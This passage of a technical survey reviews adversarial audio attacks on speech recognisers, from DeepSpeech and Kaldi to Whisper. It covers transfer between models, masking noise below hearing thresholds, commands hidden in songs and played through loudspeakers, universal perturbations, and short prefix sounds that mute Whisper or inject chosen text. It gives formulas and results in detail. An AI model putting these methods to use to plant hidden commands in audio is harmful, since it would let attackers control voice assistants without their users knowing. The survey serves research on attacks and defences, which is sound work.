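If adversarial recordings transferred from one recogniser to another, an attacker could do all the searching on their own model, without querying the target. Transfer had worked well enough in image recognition to become the usual way of attacking private models. For speech, the early evidence was two clips that Cisse and colleagues, the Houdini team, made on their own network and played to Google Voice. They concluded that "adversarial examples for speech recognition also transfer between models". But the clips only caused transcription errors, and Carlini and Wagner listed as an open question whether one recording could make several recognisers write the same chosen text.

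Abdullah and colleagues tested that with nine copies of DeepSpeech. They trained all nine on the same audiobook recordings with the same settings except the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values and other random parts of training. They took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's method to alter each one so that a copy would transcribe it as one of 11 chosen phrases, such as "open the door" and "text mom i need money". This produced 17,243 altered files, some with faint noise and others with louder noise that gave the attacked copy high confidence in its transcription.

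No file made any other copy output the intended phrase, or even rank it among its ten most probable transcripts. The researchers then trained another nine copies, this time also keeping the seed the same, and again no file transferred. A second attack, which does not stop as soon as it succeeds, produced about 240,000 more files, and none of those transferred either. That total is the paper's own and leaves out one of the nine phrases in its table.

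The evidence is narrower than it looks from the counts. The 17,243 files come from at most 1,078 pairings of a recording with a phrase, and many are successive versions from a single search. All the recognisers were DeepSpeech. Still, an attacker could hardly hope for better conditions than having a near-twin of the target, and none of the pairings succeeded, which is a clear result for this design.

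Abdullah and colleagues blamed the graphics processors used in training, which do not perform every calculation in the same order on every run. Tiny differences accumulate until two copies trained with the same seed have different boundaries between texts. This doesn't explain why the differences matter so much in speech recognition, because image networks are trained on the same hardware, yet adversarial examples that fool one often fool another.

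To test the easiest possible case, the group also replaced the unrelated target phrase with the transcript that the attacked copy ranked second most likely, so that "Mary had a little lamb" might become "Mary belittled a lamb". Even then, only 6.5% of the faint examples and 40% of the louder, high-confidence ones transferred. For the third most likely transcript, the rates were 3% and 31%. The extra noise probably helps because it pushes the recording well past the boundary in the attacked copy, so the attack can still work on another copy whose boundary is somewhat different.

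The survey found one partial exception among attacks that use gradients. Altered songs made for Kaldi also fooled iFlytek, a Chinese commercial recogniser, but not DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues suspected that iFlytek had fine-tuned (trained further) the same Kaldi model, which may leave most of the boundaries unchanged. Researchers were still studying transfer between fine-tuned recognisers in October 2026, when *TransferBreaker* appeared.

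### Taking a small recogniser apart

To find out what blocks transfer, the Florida group needed a recogniser that allowed some of it. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues first removed parts of DeepSpeech, but got 0% transfer whatever they removed. They then built a small recogniser with about 250,000 parameters that recognises only the spoken digits one to nine. Like DeepSpeech, it computes MFCCs, passes them through a recurrent network and outputs a character for each frame.

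They trained five copies and altered recordings of each digit so that a copy would recognise them as each of the other digits. They did not limit the noise, and they kept only examples that the attacked copy classified as the intended digit with over 99% confidence. On average, 42% of these also worked on another copy. They then changed one thing at a time and retrained all five copies after each change.

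| Change to the digit recogniser | Examples that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Learned layers in place of MFCCs | 60% |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label for the whole clip in place of characters per frame | 99% |
| 30 words in place of 9 | 19% |
| Sequences of four digits in place of single digits | 4% |
| Pictures of digits in place of sound | 19% |

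An ordinary image network with the same number of parameters, trained on handwritten digits, gave 100%.

For the last row, the researchers unrolled each picture into one long line of pixels and fed it to the recogniser as if it were a recording. These examples transferred less often than the spoken ones. This is an odd way to treat a picture, so the result is weak evidence about images in general, but it suggests that the recogniser's design hinders transfer more than the kind of signal does.

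The form of the recogniser's output has the most effect on whether an example transfers. Nearly every example transferred when the recogniser gave a single label for a whole clip, as an image classifier does. When the recogniser outputs characters, the noise must produce the right character in enough of the frames to spell the word, and one bad frame can make the text wrong.

A simple calculation accounts for the drop from 42% to 4%. If each of four digits transferred independently with a probability of 0.42, all four would do so with a probability of

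$$0.42^4 \approx 0.03$$

which is close to what the group measured. For a 15-word sentence the same rule gives about two in a million. Real words are not independent, and a large recogniser has a bigger vocabulary, so this is only a rough guide. But it shows how an attack could carry over quite well word by word and still almost never deliver a sentence.

A second survey, *SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), also compares the scale of image and speech models. A classic network for handwritten digits takes in 784 pixels and scores ten classes. One Kaldi model takes in 8,000 samples per second of sound and gives 8,629 scores for possible pronunciations. A language model and other components then process those scores, and their interactions may undo a perturbation.

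The 88% in the table came from a small-scale experiment and does not carry over to real systems. When Abdullah and colleagues trained full-size recognisers without a recurrent network, transfer was still zero. They concluded that accurate recognisers need the features that block transfer, so real recognisers would probably remain resistant.

### Recognisers with the same pretraining

Within months, Abdullah co-wrote a paper that found a large exception. By 2022, the training of many of the best recognisers began with self-supervised learning, in which the network processes a great deal of speech without transcripts and learns to predict parts of the sound that the training program has hidden. Engineers then fine-tune it on a smaller amount of transcribed speech. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) added noise at about 3% of the speech's amplitude to make 85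 recordings that fooled two such recognisers at once. They then gave the same files to 12 other recognisers.

| Recognisers | Share of the attacker's words produced | Word error rate on the real sentence (capped at 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained on the same kind of audiobook recordings | 50% to 81% | 100% |
| Two pretrained partly or wholly on other speech | 20% to 22% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6% to 8% | 63% to 91% |

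The middle column is one minus the word error rate measured against the attacker's text, so partly correct sentences count towards it. A figure of 81% means that most words came out as intended, not that 81% of the recordings produced the exact text.

The right-hand column helps explain Houdini's results. Even recognisers that did not output the attacker's sentence mistranscribed most of the real one, so errors transfer between recognisers far more easily than chosen texts do. Houdini's Google Voice clips only had to cause errors.

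To check that pretraining was the cause, the researchers trained versions of one network, Wav2Vec2, without it. Examples made on one pretrained version caused other pretrained versions to output 25% to 47% of the target's characters. When examples made on a pretrained version were tested on an unpretrained one, or the reverse, the figure never exceeded 12%, which is below the 15% to 20% that two unrelated sentences share by this measure. The unpretrained versions were also less accurate, which could have explained the gap, so the researchers tested pretrained versions with similarly poor accuracy. Examples made on the better pretrained versions still worked on these.

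While searching for the noise, the researchers ran the attacked networks with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step, so that the noise could not rely on any particular unit. Without dropout, the search finished sooner, but the noise no longer transferred to other recognisers.

Olivier and colleagues then tested directly whether precise targets make transfer fail. On five small recognisers, they tried only to add the word "But" to the start of an otherwise correct transcript, and 18% of the examples transferred, compared with none for whole sentences in the earlier survey. They also made an image attack more like a speech attack by specifying the network's top several labels in order, not just the first. Success on the attacked network stayed above 95%, while transfer fell from over 30% to about 10%, roughly the rate expected by chance.

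Olivier and colleagues hypothesise that an attack with a precise target depends on many of the patterns a network has learned, so it transfers only if the other network has learned most of the same ones. Speech is full of redundant cues, so a network trained only on transcripts can learn almost any sufficient set of patterns. A network trained to predict hidden sound must learn nearly all of them, which would make separately trained networks more alike. The researchers did not measure how much the learned patterns overlap.

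They expected practical attacks as soon as companies deployed such recognisers. In their results, however, the attacks' success depended on what the attacker knew about the training data. On the two recognisers pretrained on different speech, only about one word in five was transcribed as the attacker wanted, which is enough to ruin a transcript but seldom enough to issue a command.

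## 2018 to 2021: quieter noise, loudspeakers, and one noise for many recordings

By early 2018, an attacker who knew DeepSpeech's parameters could alter a recording so that the system transcribed it as any sentence the attacker chose. But people could often hear the added noise, the attack failed when the altered file was played through a loudspeaker, and the attacker had to run a long search for each recording. Several groups worked on these limits over the next three years, and most of them reduced one while making another worse.

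### Hiding noise under louder sounds

Carlini and Wagner capped the peak of the noise without accounting for how people hear. A loud sound makes quieter sounds close to it in pitch or time inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. MP3 encoders use this effect to calculate which parts of a recording people will not hear, and store those parts roughly or not at all. An attacker can do the same calculation and put the noise in those parts.

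The calculation gives a hearing threshold for each frequency in each short frame, the level a sound must reach before a listener notices it. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, start from the peaks in a frame's spectrum, because each peak hides quieter sounds around it. They measure the distance between pitches in Barks, a scale that splits the main range of hearing into 24 bands. By their formulas, a peak of 80 dB near 1,250 Hz hides anything below about 71 dB at the same pitch. It hides sounds below 59 dB one Bark higher, near 1,450 Hz, but only those below 44 dB one Bark lower, near 1,080 Hz.

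The threshold for the frame adds up the effects of all the peaks, together with the faintest sound a person can hear in silence:

$$\theta_x(k) = 10 \log_{10}\left(10^{q(k)/10} + \sum_{m} 10^{T_m(k)/10}\right)$$

Here *q*(*k*) is the quietest level people can hear in silence at frequency *k*, and *T*ₘ(*k*) is the level below which peak *m* hides sounds at that frequency. The threshold is therefore high during a loud vowel and low in a pause.

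Schönherr and colleagues, at Ruhr University Bochum, used a threshold of this kind in 2018 against Kaldi, the open recogniser that combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model. At every step of the search, their program works out how much room remains in each frame *t* at each frequency *k*:

$$\Phi(t,k) = H(t,k) - D(t,k) + \lambda$$

*H* is the threshold, *D* is the current level of the noise, and *λ* is an allowance in decibels. The program sets negative values to zero, rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the gradient by the results. Where the noise is at least *λ* decibels over the threshold (20 dB if *λ* is 20), the multiplier is zero and the search adds no more noise.

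The group also chose when each sound of the hidden sentence should occur. Spreading the sentence evenly over the clip is inefficient, so they used forced alignment, a Kaldi routine that normally matches a transcript to its recording during training. Here it found the moments in the original clip that best suit each sound.

When the attack ignored the threshold, Kaldi's output differed from the attacker's text by a word error rate of only 1.4%, but the noise exceeded the threshold by 11.6 dB on the group's measure. With the threshold and an allowance of 20 dB, the excess fell to 7.0 dB, but the error rate rose to 64%, so the attack usually failed. Adding forced alignment reduced the error rate to 36% and the excess to 5.5 dB. With an allowance of 40 dB and a search of up to 5,000 steps, Kaldi transcribed 98 of 100 randomly chosen speech clips as the exact target text. The targets had no more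 than six speech sounds per second. Running 500 steps on a ten-second file took under two minutes on an ordinary six-core processor, while Carlini and Wagner needed an hour for one example.

Twenty-two people transcribed original and altered clips, with word error rates of 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered clips. Nobody wrote down any of the hidden text, apart from short words such as "is" that the original sentence also contained. The speech therefore stayed intelligible. To test whether the noise was audible, the group asked listeners to rate clips from 0 to 100 against the original. The 27 listeners whose ratings counted scored clips made with the threshold well above clips made without it, but they usually scored the original higher still.

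Noise hidden in the parts of a recording that MP3 discards is vulnerable to MP3 compression. When the group compressed their clips to MP3, Kaldi no longer transcribed the hidden sentence, but it did not recover the original one either. They expected that training a recogniser on MP3 files would only push attackers towards noise that people can hear.

### How audible the early noise was

Qin and colleagues, who included Carlini and Goodfellow, attacked Lingvo, a Google recogniser that reads the whole clip and then writes the text piece by piece, choosing which part of the sound to attend to as it goes. It doesn't use CTC, so the attack uses the ordinary training loss, cross-entropy, with a second term for audibility:

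$$\ell(x, \delta, y) = \ell_{\text{net}}(f(x+\delta), y) + \alpha \cdot \ell_\theta(x, \delta)$$

$$\ell_\theta(x, \delta) = \frac{1}{\lfloor N/2 \rfloor + 1} \sum_{k} \max\left(\bar{p}_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\right)$$

The first term measures how far the output is from the target text *y*. In the second, *p̄*_δ(*k*) is the noise level at frequency *k*, and *N* is the frame length, here 2,048 samples. Noise under the threshold adds nothing to the second term, so the search does not push it any lower.

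Minimising both terms from the start worked badly, because large noise that fools the network is hard to reduce below the threshold afterwards. Qin and colleagues therefore split the search into two stages. For the first 1,000 steps, *α* is zero and the program looks for small noise under a falling limit on its peak, much as Carlini and Wagner had done. For the next 4,000 steps, it removes that limit and adds the audibility term. The program raises *α* by a fifth whenever a check finds that Lingvo still transcribes the target, and lowers it by the same fraction when a less frequent check finds that it doesn't. The noise may end up larger than before in places, provided that a louder sound masks it.

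Qin and colleagues made 1,000 adversarial examples from audiobook clips. The target for each was an unrelated sentence about as long as the original. Lingvo transcribed every target exactly, though it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without a mistake.

They then compared these examples with new ones they made using Carlini and Wagner's method for 100 of the same clips and targets. They recruited 80 people online, excluded three who failed simple control questions, and split the group among three tests. Everyone wore headphones and could replay the clips.

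| Question | Unaltered clips | Carlini–Wagner method | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain noise? ("yes") | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which of two clips is more natural? (chose the original over the altered one) | – | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two clips identical? ("yes", compared with the original) | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The middle column gives the results of a listening test that Carlini and Wagner had not run. People reported noise in two clips out of three, without hearing the original for comparison. The result applies to Carlini and Wagner's method but not exactly to their January 2018 clips, because the clips in the test targeted a different recogniser and the researchers give no decibel figure for them.

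Masking closed most of the gap, and the remaining difference between 23% and 19% could be due to chance. In a direct comparison, though, listeners still picked out the original 66% of the time. If they guessed whenever they heard no difference, they heard one in about a third of the pairs. "Imperceptible" is therefore a little too strong, but a person who hears only one clip would probably suspect nothing, and that is the situation that matters to an attacker.

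With masking, noise can also be louder yet harder to hear. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, made DeepSpeech transcribe 100 clips as "open the door", with and without a masking term. The masking term lowered the average signal-to-noise ratio from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, which means the noise had about one and a half times the amplitude. Yet the clips' score on PESQ, an automatic estimate of how good speech sounds to a listener, rose from 3.3 to 4.0 out of a maximum of 4.5.

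### Commands inside songs

Work on attacks played through loudspeakers began at almost the same time as Carlini and Wagner's work. *CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) hid spoken commands in music. For each frame of sound, Kaldi's network scores thousands of labels for pieces of speech sounds. The team had a speech synthesiser say the command, noted the most probable label in each frame, and altered a song by gradient descent until its labels matched the command's. They dropped repeated frames to keep the altered stretch short. Like the 2016 hidden commands, this relied on recognisers' tolerance of very fast speech.

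Given the audio files directly, Kaldi recognised every word of 12 commands in more than 200 altered songs. The signal-to-noise ratio was between 14 and 18.6 dB. Yuan and colleagues put the change at under 4%, which is true of the noise's power, but its amplitude was 12% to 20% of the music's.

These files didn't work when played through the air, so the team added fresh random noise to the song during the search to represent the hiss and distortion of loudspeakers and microphones, but did not model echoes. They played two commands, of 10 and 12 words, in a meeting room measuring 16 by 8 metres. An iPhone 6S recorded them from 1.5 metres away, and the team ran the recordings through Kaldi. A small JBL loudspeaker gave the best results, 90% and 96%, while a laptop and a broadcast loudspeaker gave between 60% and 82%.

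Yuan and colleagues define these rates as the share of words that Kaldi got right, not the share of complete commands. If word errors were independent, Kaldi would get the whole 12-word command right about three times in five at a 96% rate. They suggest repeating a command several times in one song, since one success is enough.

The songs needed much more noise for the commands to work when played over the air. The signal-to-noise ratio dropped to between 1.3 and 1.7 dB, so the noise had more than 80% of the amplitude of the music. In a survey of 204 people, 65% heard something abnormal in these songs, compared with 15% to 28% for the direct-input songs, depending on the genre. None of them made out a word of the commands. Only 2% thought the noise was part of the song, but most blamed the loudspeaker or a radio, or had no explanation, so the songs might still be good enough for an attacker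 who only needs to avoid suspicion.

The team could take this only so far, because training against stronger noise made the altered song's MFCCs less like the original's and more like the spoken command's. When they used silence instead of a song, the result sounded much like the command itself. With a song, the music's own sounds combined with the added noise to form the speech sounds that Kaldi recognised.

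### Rehearsing in many rooms

An echoing room does more to a sound than add hiss. If someone makes one sharp click, a microphone records the click and then a trail of weaker copies as the sound bounces off walls and furniture. Engineers call this recording the room's impulse response, *h*. Any other sound played from the same spot reaches the microphone as a sum of delayed, weakened copies of itself:

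$$x_h(n) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} h(m)\, x(n-m)$$

where *M* is the length of the response in samples. Each recorded sample therefore mixes together thousands of earlier ones, and noise that depends on exact values doesn't survive. The sum is simple arithmetic, however, so the attacker can put it in front of the recogniser and carry the gradient back through it.

The response changes with the room and with every movement of the loudspeaker or microphone, so the attacker can't know it beforehand. With expectation over transformation, which Carlini and Wagner had used to handle random noise, the attacker draws a different response at each step and searches for noise that works on average across them.

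Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, did this with 615 responses that other researchers had recorded in real rooms. Their target was DeepSpeech:

$$\text{minimise } \mathbb{E}_{h,\, w}\left[\ell\left(h * (x + B(\delta)) + w,\; t\right) + \epsilon \|\delta\|\right]$$

The star stands for the echo sum above, and *w* is random noise. *B* is a filter that keeps only the part of the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, because loudspeakers and microphones may not carry the rest.

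Researchers altered two four-second clips, one from a Bach cello suite and one from a pop song, so that DeepSpeech would transcribe them as "hello world", "open the door" or "ok google". They played the clips in a meeting room from a loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone, and also broadcast them by FM to a portable radio in the same room. For each of the six combinations of clip and phrase, they found a version that worked ten times out of ten through both the loudspeaker and the radio.

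The signal-to-noise ratios for those versions ranged from 13.4 dB for "open the door" in the pop song to 0.2 dB for "ok google" in the Bach, so the noise had 21% to 98% of the music's amplitude. Accepting success in only half the plays made the noise quieter in every case, by 0.4 to 6.1 dB.

Echo simulation accounted for much of the improvement, reducing the noise needed for "hello world" from about 1.6 times as large as the music to 34% of the Bach and 26% of the pop song. The researchers found no version that worked when they removed either the filter or the random noise *w*.

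The perfect scores overstate the method's reliability, however. For each combination, the pair played up to 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest one that never failed. A version that works 90% of the time gets ten out of ten about once in three tries, so a search over hundreds of versions will probably select some that passed by luck. The pair also chose the versions by testing them with the same equipment in the same room, and the Bochum group later objected that an attacker would need access to the room to do this.

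Twenty-five people judged each clip, and between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal, with comments such as "a bad Skype connection". No one heard the hidden phrase, and at most 8% picked it from a list of eight. Yakura and Sakuma call the clips "almost unnoticeable", which is fair for the hidden phrase, but many listeners noticed the noise.

Qin and colleagues tried whole sentences, but only in simulation. They generated 1,000 random rooms for the search and another 100 for the test, each with its own size, reverberation time, and loudspeaker and microphone positions. They first found noise that worked in a single simulated room. They then raised the limit on the noise by 300 or 400 units on the 16-bit scale and searched for noise that worked in ten random rooms at once.

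In the test rooms, Lingvo produced the attacker's sentence exactly in 63% of cases with the smaller increase and 65% with the larger one. It transcribed the unaltered clips exactly in only 31% of cases there. Examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method, and Qin's own masked examples, succeeded in 0% of cases. The tests used no loudspeakers or microphones, and the researchers say their examples do not fully work over the air.

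### Quiet and robust at once

A natural next step was to combine both terms in one search, averaging over rooms while penalising noise above the threshold. Qin and colleagues had reason to expect this to work because a room changes the speech and the noise in nearly the same way. Noise that the speech covers in the file should therefore stay covered after the room adds echoes.

Masking worked only in part. Success in the simulated rooms fell from 63% to about 50%. The researchers could refine 81% of the robust examples, and the other 19% stopped working. If the 50% covers only the refined examples, the rate for all the robust examples is nearer 40%. Listeners reported noise in 83% of the robust clips with masking, compared with 100% without it and 6% for unaltered speech, so noise strong enough to survive the echoes was mostly still audible.

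Szurley and Kolter played a masked and room-trained attack on DeepSpeech through a real loudspeaker, but in an anechoic chamber, a laboratory room whose walls absorb nearly all echoes. With one loudspeaker at a moderate volume, they report word error rates of 3.0 and 4.0, depending on the decoder. By their formula, a rate of 3.0 means nine mistakes on their three-word target. Even if the figures are instead counts of wrong words, the attack failed. It did better when one loudspeaker played the original and a second, 10 cm away, played the noise. With a microphone 15 cm from them, DeepSpeech with a language model wrote "open the door" exactly in three out of four plays.

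The most realistic test was in *Imperio*, by Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) at Bochum. They picked rooms at random, from 2 to 15 metres in length and width, and added the echo sum to Kaldi's network as an extra layer. They then played each of 20 altered speech clips five times in a laboratory and counted the clips that Kaldi transcribed exactly as the attacker wanted. The laboratory was 8 metres by 7, and the loudspeaker was about 3 metres from the microphone.

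Without hearing thresholds, at most 5 of the 20 succeeded. When the researchers changed the laboratory's walls so that echoes lasted longer, at most 2 did. With thresholds, two of three versions of the attack had no successes and the third had 2, even with short echoes. The noise in that third version averaged about half the amplitude of the speech. Thresholds made the noise 2.3 dB quieter but raised the word error rate, measured against the attacker's text, from 33% to 70%.

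The same clips, without thresholds, occasionally worked in rooms the group had not planned for: 2 of 20 in a lecture room, 1 in a meeting room and 1 in an office. One clip worked in the office with the loudspeaker outside the open door. Oddly, for speech, clips trained on rooms of every kind did better in the laboratory than clips trained on rooms like it (5 successes against 2). The group argued that an attacker does not need a high success rate, because they can prepare many clips and play whichever works. That is true, but the attacker still has to find out which clip works in a room they may never have entered.

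Dörr and colleagues cite a success rate of up to 3.7% in real playback for an attack with MP3-style masking and simulated rooms. The description fits *Imperio*, but the rate is lower than *Imperio*'s best results. A later test also found that masking made an attack less accurate in real playback. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) optimised for robustness and imperceptibility together from the first step. They simulated eight new rooms at every round and shifted each copy by a random delay, so that the noise wouldn't depend on where the frames began. They then played clips with targets of four to nine words in an office, at distances of 0.5, 2 and 3 metres. Masking made the noise quieter and harder for 25 listeners to notice, but it raised the word error rate against the target.

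### One noise for any recording

All these attacks compute new noise for each recording, so they can't be used on live speech. In 2019, Neekhara and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, San Diego, looked for a universal perturbation, a single noise that causes errors on many recordings, including ones not used to compute it. Researchers had already found such noises for images. An attacker could compute one in advance and add it to whatever someone says.

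They gave up control of the output. A clip counted as a success if the noise changed more than half of the transcript's characters.

Their noise *v* lasts about nine seconds, or 150,000 samples, and the program cuts it or pads it with silence to fit each clip. It builds the noise from 5,000 Common Voice recordings:

1. Start with *v* at zero and take the first recording.
2. If the recording plus *v* already gives a bad enough transcript, go on to the next one.
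3. Otherwise, search for a small extra noise *r* that makes the transcript bad enough, and add it to *v*.
4. Cut back any sample of *v* that exceeds a fixed limit.
5. Keep going through the recordings until *v* succeeds on a large enough share of a separate set.

For step 3, the program minimises

$$J(r) = c\|r\|^2 - \text{CTC}\left(f(x_i + v + r),\; C(x_i)\right)$$

where *C*(*x*ᵢ) is DeepSpeech's own transcript of recording *i*. The minus sign means that the search makes this transcript less probable. Every recording nudges *v* a little, and nudges that help with only one recording tend to disappear under the limit or under later changes.

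On recordings that the search had not used, a noise at about −32 dB succeeded 89% of the time, and one at −38 dB succeeded 72% of the time. With the −32 dB noise, correcting a transcript took more character edits on average than the original had characters, so DeepSpeech was inserting text as well as changing it. That noise is about as loud as Carlini and Wagner's average and far quieter than anything that worked through a loudspeaker.

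Neekhara and colleagues then added the same noises to recordings for a recogniser based on WaveNet, a network design that works on long stretches of sound without recurrence. The attack succeeded on 27% of recordings at −38 dB, 42% at −32 dB and 63% at −30 dB. *SoK* found that chosen sentences almost never carried over between recognisers, so this is further evidence that plain errors transfer more easily than chosen sentences. It is unclear how much of this success comes from the design of the noise, because the group ran its random-noise control only on DeepSpeech and the WaveNet model may cope worse with any noise.

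The noise also started at the same moment as each clip and was fed in as a file rather than played aloud. A device playing the noise in a room would start at an arbitrary point in someone's sentence. Noise that only has to cause errors may tolerate this better than noise that has to produce a particular sentence, but the experiments did not test it.

### What each gain cost

The table below gives the noise as a share of the recording's amplitude where the researchers reported a signal-to-noise ratio, and as a share of its peak amplitude for the universal noise. Where they reported only listeners' answers, the table shows those instead.

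| Study | Recogniser | What the attacker achieved | How the sound arrived | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schönherr and colleagues, masking | Kaldi | Chosen sentence, up to 98% of clips | File | About 13% |
| Qin and colleagues, masking | Lingvo | Chosen sentence, 100% | File | 23% of answers reported noise (19% for unaltered clips) |
| Qin and colleagues, rooms | Lingvo | Chosen sentence, 63% to 65% | Simulated rooms | 100% reported noise (6% for unaltered clips) |
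| Qin and colleagues, both | Lingvo | Chosen sentence, about 50% | Simulated rooms | 83% reported noise |
| Yuan and colleagues | Kaldi | All words of 12 commands | File | 12% to 20% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Kaldi | 60% to 96% of the words in commands of 10 and 12 words | Real microphone, 1.5 m, meeting room | 82% to 86% |
| Yakura and Sakuma | DeepSpeech | Two- or three-word phrase, 100% of plays | Real microphone, 0.5 m, meeting room | 21% to 98% |
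| Szurley and Kolter, both | DeepSpeech | "Open the door", 3 of 4 plays | Real microphone, 15 cm, two loudspeakers, no echoes | Not given for this test |
| Schönherr and colleagues, rooms | Kaldi | Chosen sentence, 5 of 20 clips | Real microphone, about 3 m, laboratory | About 42% |
| Schönherr and colleagues, both | Kaldi | Chosen sentence, 2 of 20 clips | Real microphone, about 3 m, laboratory | About 53% |
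| Neekhara and colleagues | DeepSpeech | Errors in over half the characters, 89% of clips | File, same noise for every clip | About 2.4% |
| Neekhara and colleagues | WaveNet-based | The same, 42% of clips | File, same noise for every clip | About 2.4% |

The rows come from different recognisers, clips and phrase lengths, so comparisons between groups are only a rough guide. Comparisons within one group are more reliable. Yuan's team needed four to seven times as much noise amplitude when the clip reached the recogniser through a microphone instead of as a file. In the noise test, Qin's team nearly matched unaltered speech with a file, but lost that almost entirely when the clip also had to work with an echo. The two *Imperio* rows use different echo lengths, which is why the version with masking has more noise.

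No study in the table removed all three limits. *Imperio* came closest to removing two, by playing audio in real rooms and using a hearing threshold to make the noise harder to notice, but it succeeded with one clip in ten. Every study that made a system transcribe a chosen phrase from audio played through a loudspeaker computed the noise for one particular recording. The one noise that worked on many recordings did not produce a chosen phrase and was tested only in digital files.

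A universal noise is also hard to hide by masking, because the hearing threshold depends on the recording. The speaker's own vowels cover the noise, and someone who fixes the noise before the speaker talks can't know where those vowels will fall. The pauses between words contain almost no sound to cover the noise.

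## 2022 to December 2026: the same test on much better recognisers

The recognisers in the early experiments made many mistakes even on unaltered speech, so better training might have removed their weakness to crafted noise. Researchers could test this from 2022, when OpenAI released Whisper, a family of recognisers whose parameters anyone can download.

OpenAI trained the English-only versions of Whisper on 438,000 hours of transcribed speech, and the multilingual versions on those plus another 243,000 hours. The audiobook collection LibriSpeech has about 1,000 hours. Whisper also works differently from DeepSpeech. An encoder turns the recording into a sequence of numerical summaries, and a decoder writes the text piece by piece, using the sound and what it has already written. The transcript ends when the decoder outputs a special end marker. Whisper comes in five sizes, from 39 million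 to 1.55 billion parameters.

### Steady only in random noise

In October 2022, Olivier and Raj attacked every size of Whisper, using the models' parameters and feeding the audio in directly. For the untargeted attack they altered 75 audiobook recordings. They ran the same tests on a transformer recogniser trained only on LibriSpeech. The table gives word error rates for that recogniser and three of the multilingual Whisper models.

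| Recogniser | Parameters | No added noise | White noise as loud as the speech | Crafted noise at 1.8% of the speech's amplitude | Crafted noise at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech transformer | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 75.9% | 63.2% |
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% | 96.1% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% | 61.5% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% | 34.1% |

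Whisper small is the closest match for the LibriSpeech transformer in size and in accuracy on clean speech, but it was trained on hundreds of times more speech. The extra training speech made it far more accurate than the transformer under white noise but barely helped against noise crafted to cause errors, where the two were almost level.

Model size made more difference. Whisper large made less than half as many errors as Whisper tiny under the same crafted noise, so part of the early weakness was due to small models. The remaining weakness is still serious, because crafted noise at 1% of the speech's amplitude did about as much damage to Whisper large as white noise a hundred times bigger.

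Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper write "OK Google, browse to evil.com", using 17 recordings. They had to adjust Carlini and Wagner's attack before it worked well. Each of the nine Whisper models then wrote the exact sentence for 9 to 17 of the recordings. Whisper large did so for 14, but the noise averaged 4.7% of the speech's amplitude, about five times as much as the smallest English-only model needed. The researchers say they counted only noise more than 30 dB below the speech, or less than 3.2% of its amplitude, so the figure for Whisper large doesn't fit their rule. With only 17 recordings, small differences between models mean little.

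The multilingual versions had an extra weak point because they identify the language before transcribing. Noise at about 0.6% of the speech's amplitude made Whisper medium misidentify the language, and its word error rate on Armenian and Lithuanian rose above 100%. English and Italian, which make up much more of the training speech, were less affected.

These attacks had most of the same limits as those of 2018. Each needed new noise for every recording, except for one universal noise that confused the model's language detection. On Whisper medium, finding the noise took about 2 minutes for an untargeted attack and 25 minutes for a chosen sentence. The researchers called the noise nearly imperceptible but ran no listening test.

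### A sound before the speech

In 2019, Neekhara and colleagues found a single noise that spoilt the transcription of many recordings, but it had to run underneath the whole clip. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, put the sound before the speech. For each of eight Whisper models, they used the model's parameters to find a 0.64-second sound. With that sound at the start of the file, the models produced no transcript for 97.8% to 99.7% of LibriSpeech test recordings, depending on the model. A random sound of the same length had no effect.

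Silence had also been the easiest output to force from DeepSpeech in 2018, but Carlini and Wagner had to make separate noise for each recording. Whisper's design helps to explain why one sound is now enough. The sound makes the decoder output the end marker first, so it stops before transcribing any speech. Most of the recordings that the sound failed to silence were long, and Whisper still dropped many of their words.

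Each sound worked on over 90% of recordings from three collections that the search had not used: TED talks, BBC television and volunteers reading aloud. The sounds were less reliable when the researchers used Whisper to translate instead of transcribe. Whisper tiny still output no text for at least 94% of recordings in each of four languages, but Whisper medium did so for only 10.5% of the French ones. A sound made for one Whisper model was also unlikely to work on another.

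Raina and colleagues limited the sound's peak to 2% of the largest value the file can hold. For a recording that peaks at 20,000 on the 16-bit scale, that is a relative loudness of about −30 dB, close to Carlini and Wagner's average. However, the sound plays before anyone speaks, so speech does not cover it. The researchers expected it to resemble static and argued that it was too short and quiet to arouse suspicion, but did not test this on listeners.

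Raina and Gales then found a sound that made Whisper translate when the user had asked it to transcribe, as Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) recount in *GhostPrefix*. Liu and colleagues, at Michigan State University, also wanted to control the words in the output. Their October 2026 study covers 13 open recognisers, including Whisper and Wav2Vec 2.0, and assumes that the attacker knows each model's parameters. They made a separate sound, lasting half a second to three seconds, for each model and purpose.

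With direct input, the sound added "Give me a wrong answer" to the start of the transcript in 97.6% of attempts on average, and the rest stayed mostly correct. On the eight models whose decoders produce text piece by piece, another sound replaced the whole transcript with the attacker's sentence in 93.4% of attempts. The researchers report no such replacement for the five CTC models. These models have no end marker, so a sound at the start can't cut off the words that follow.

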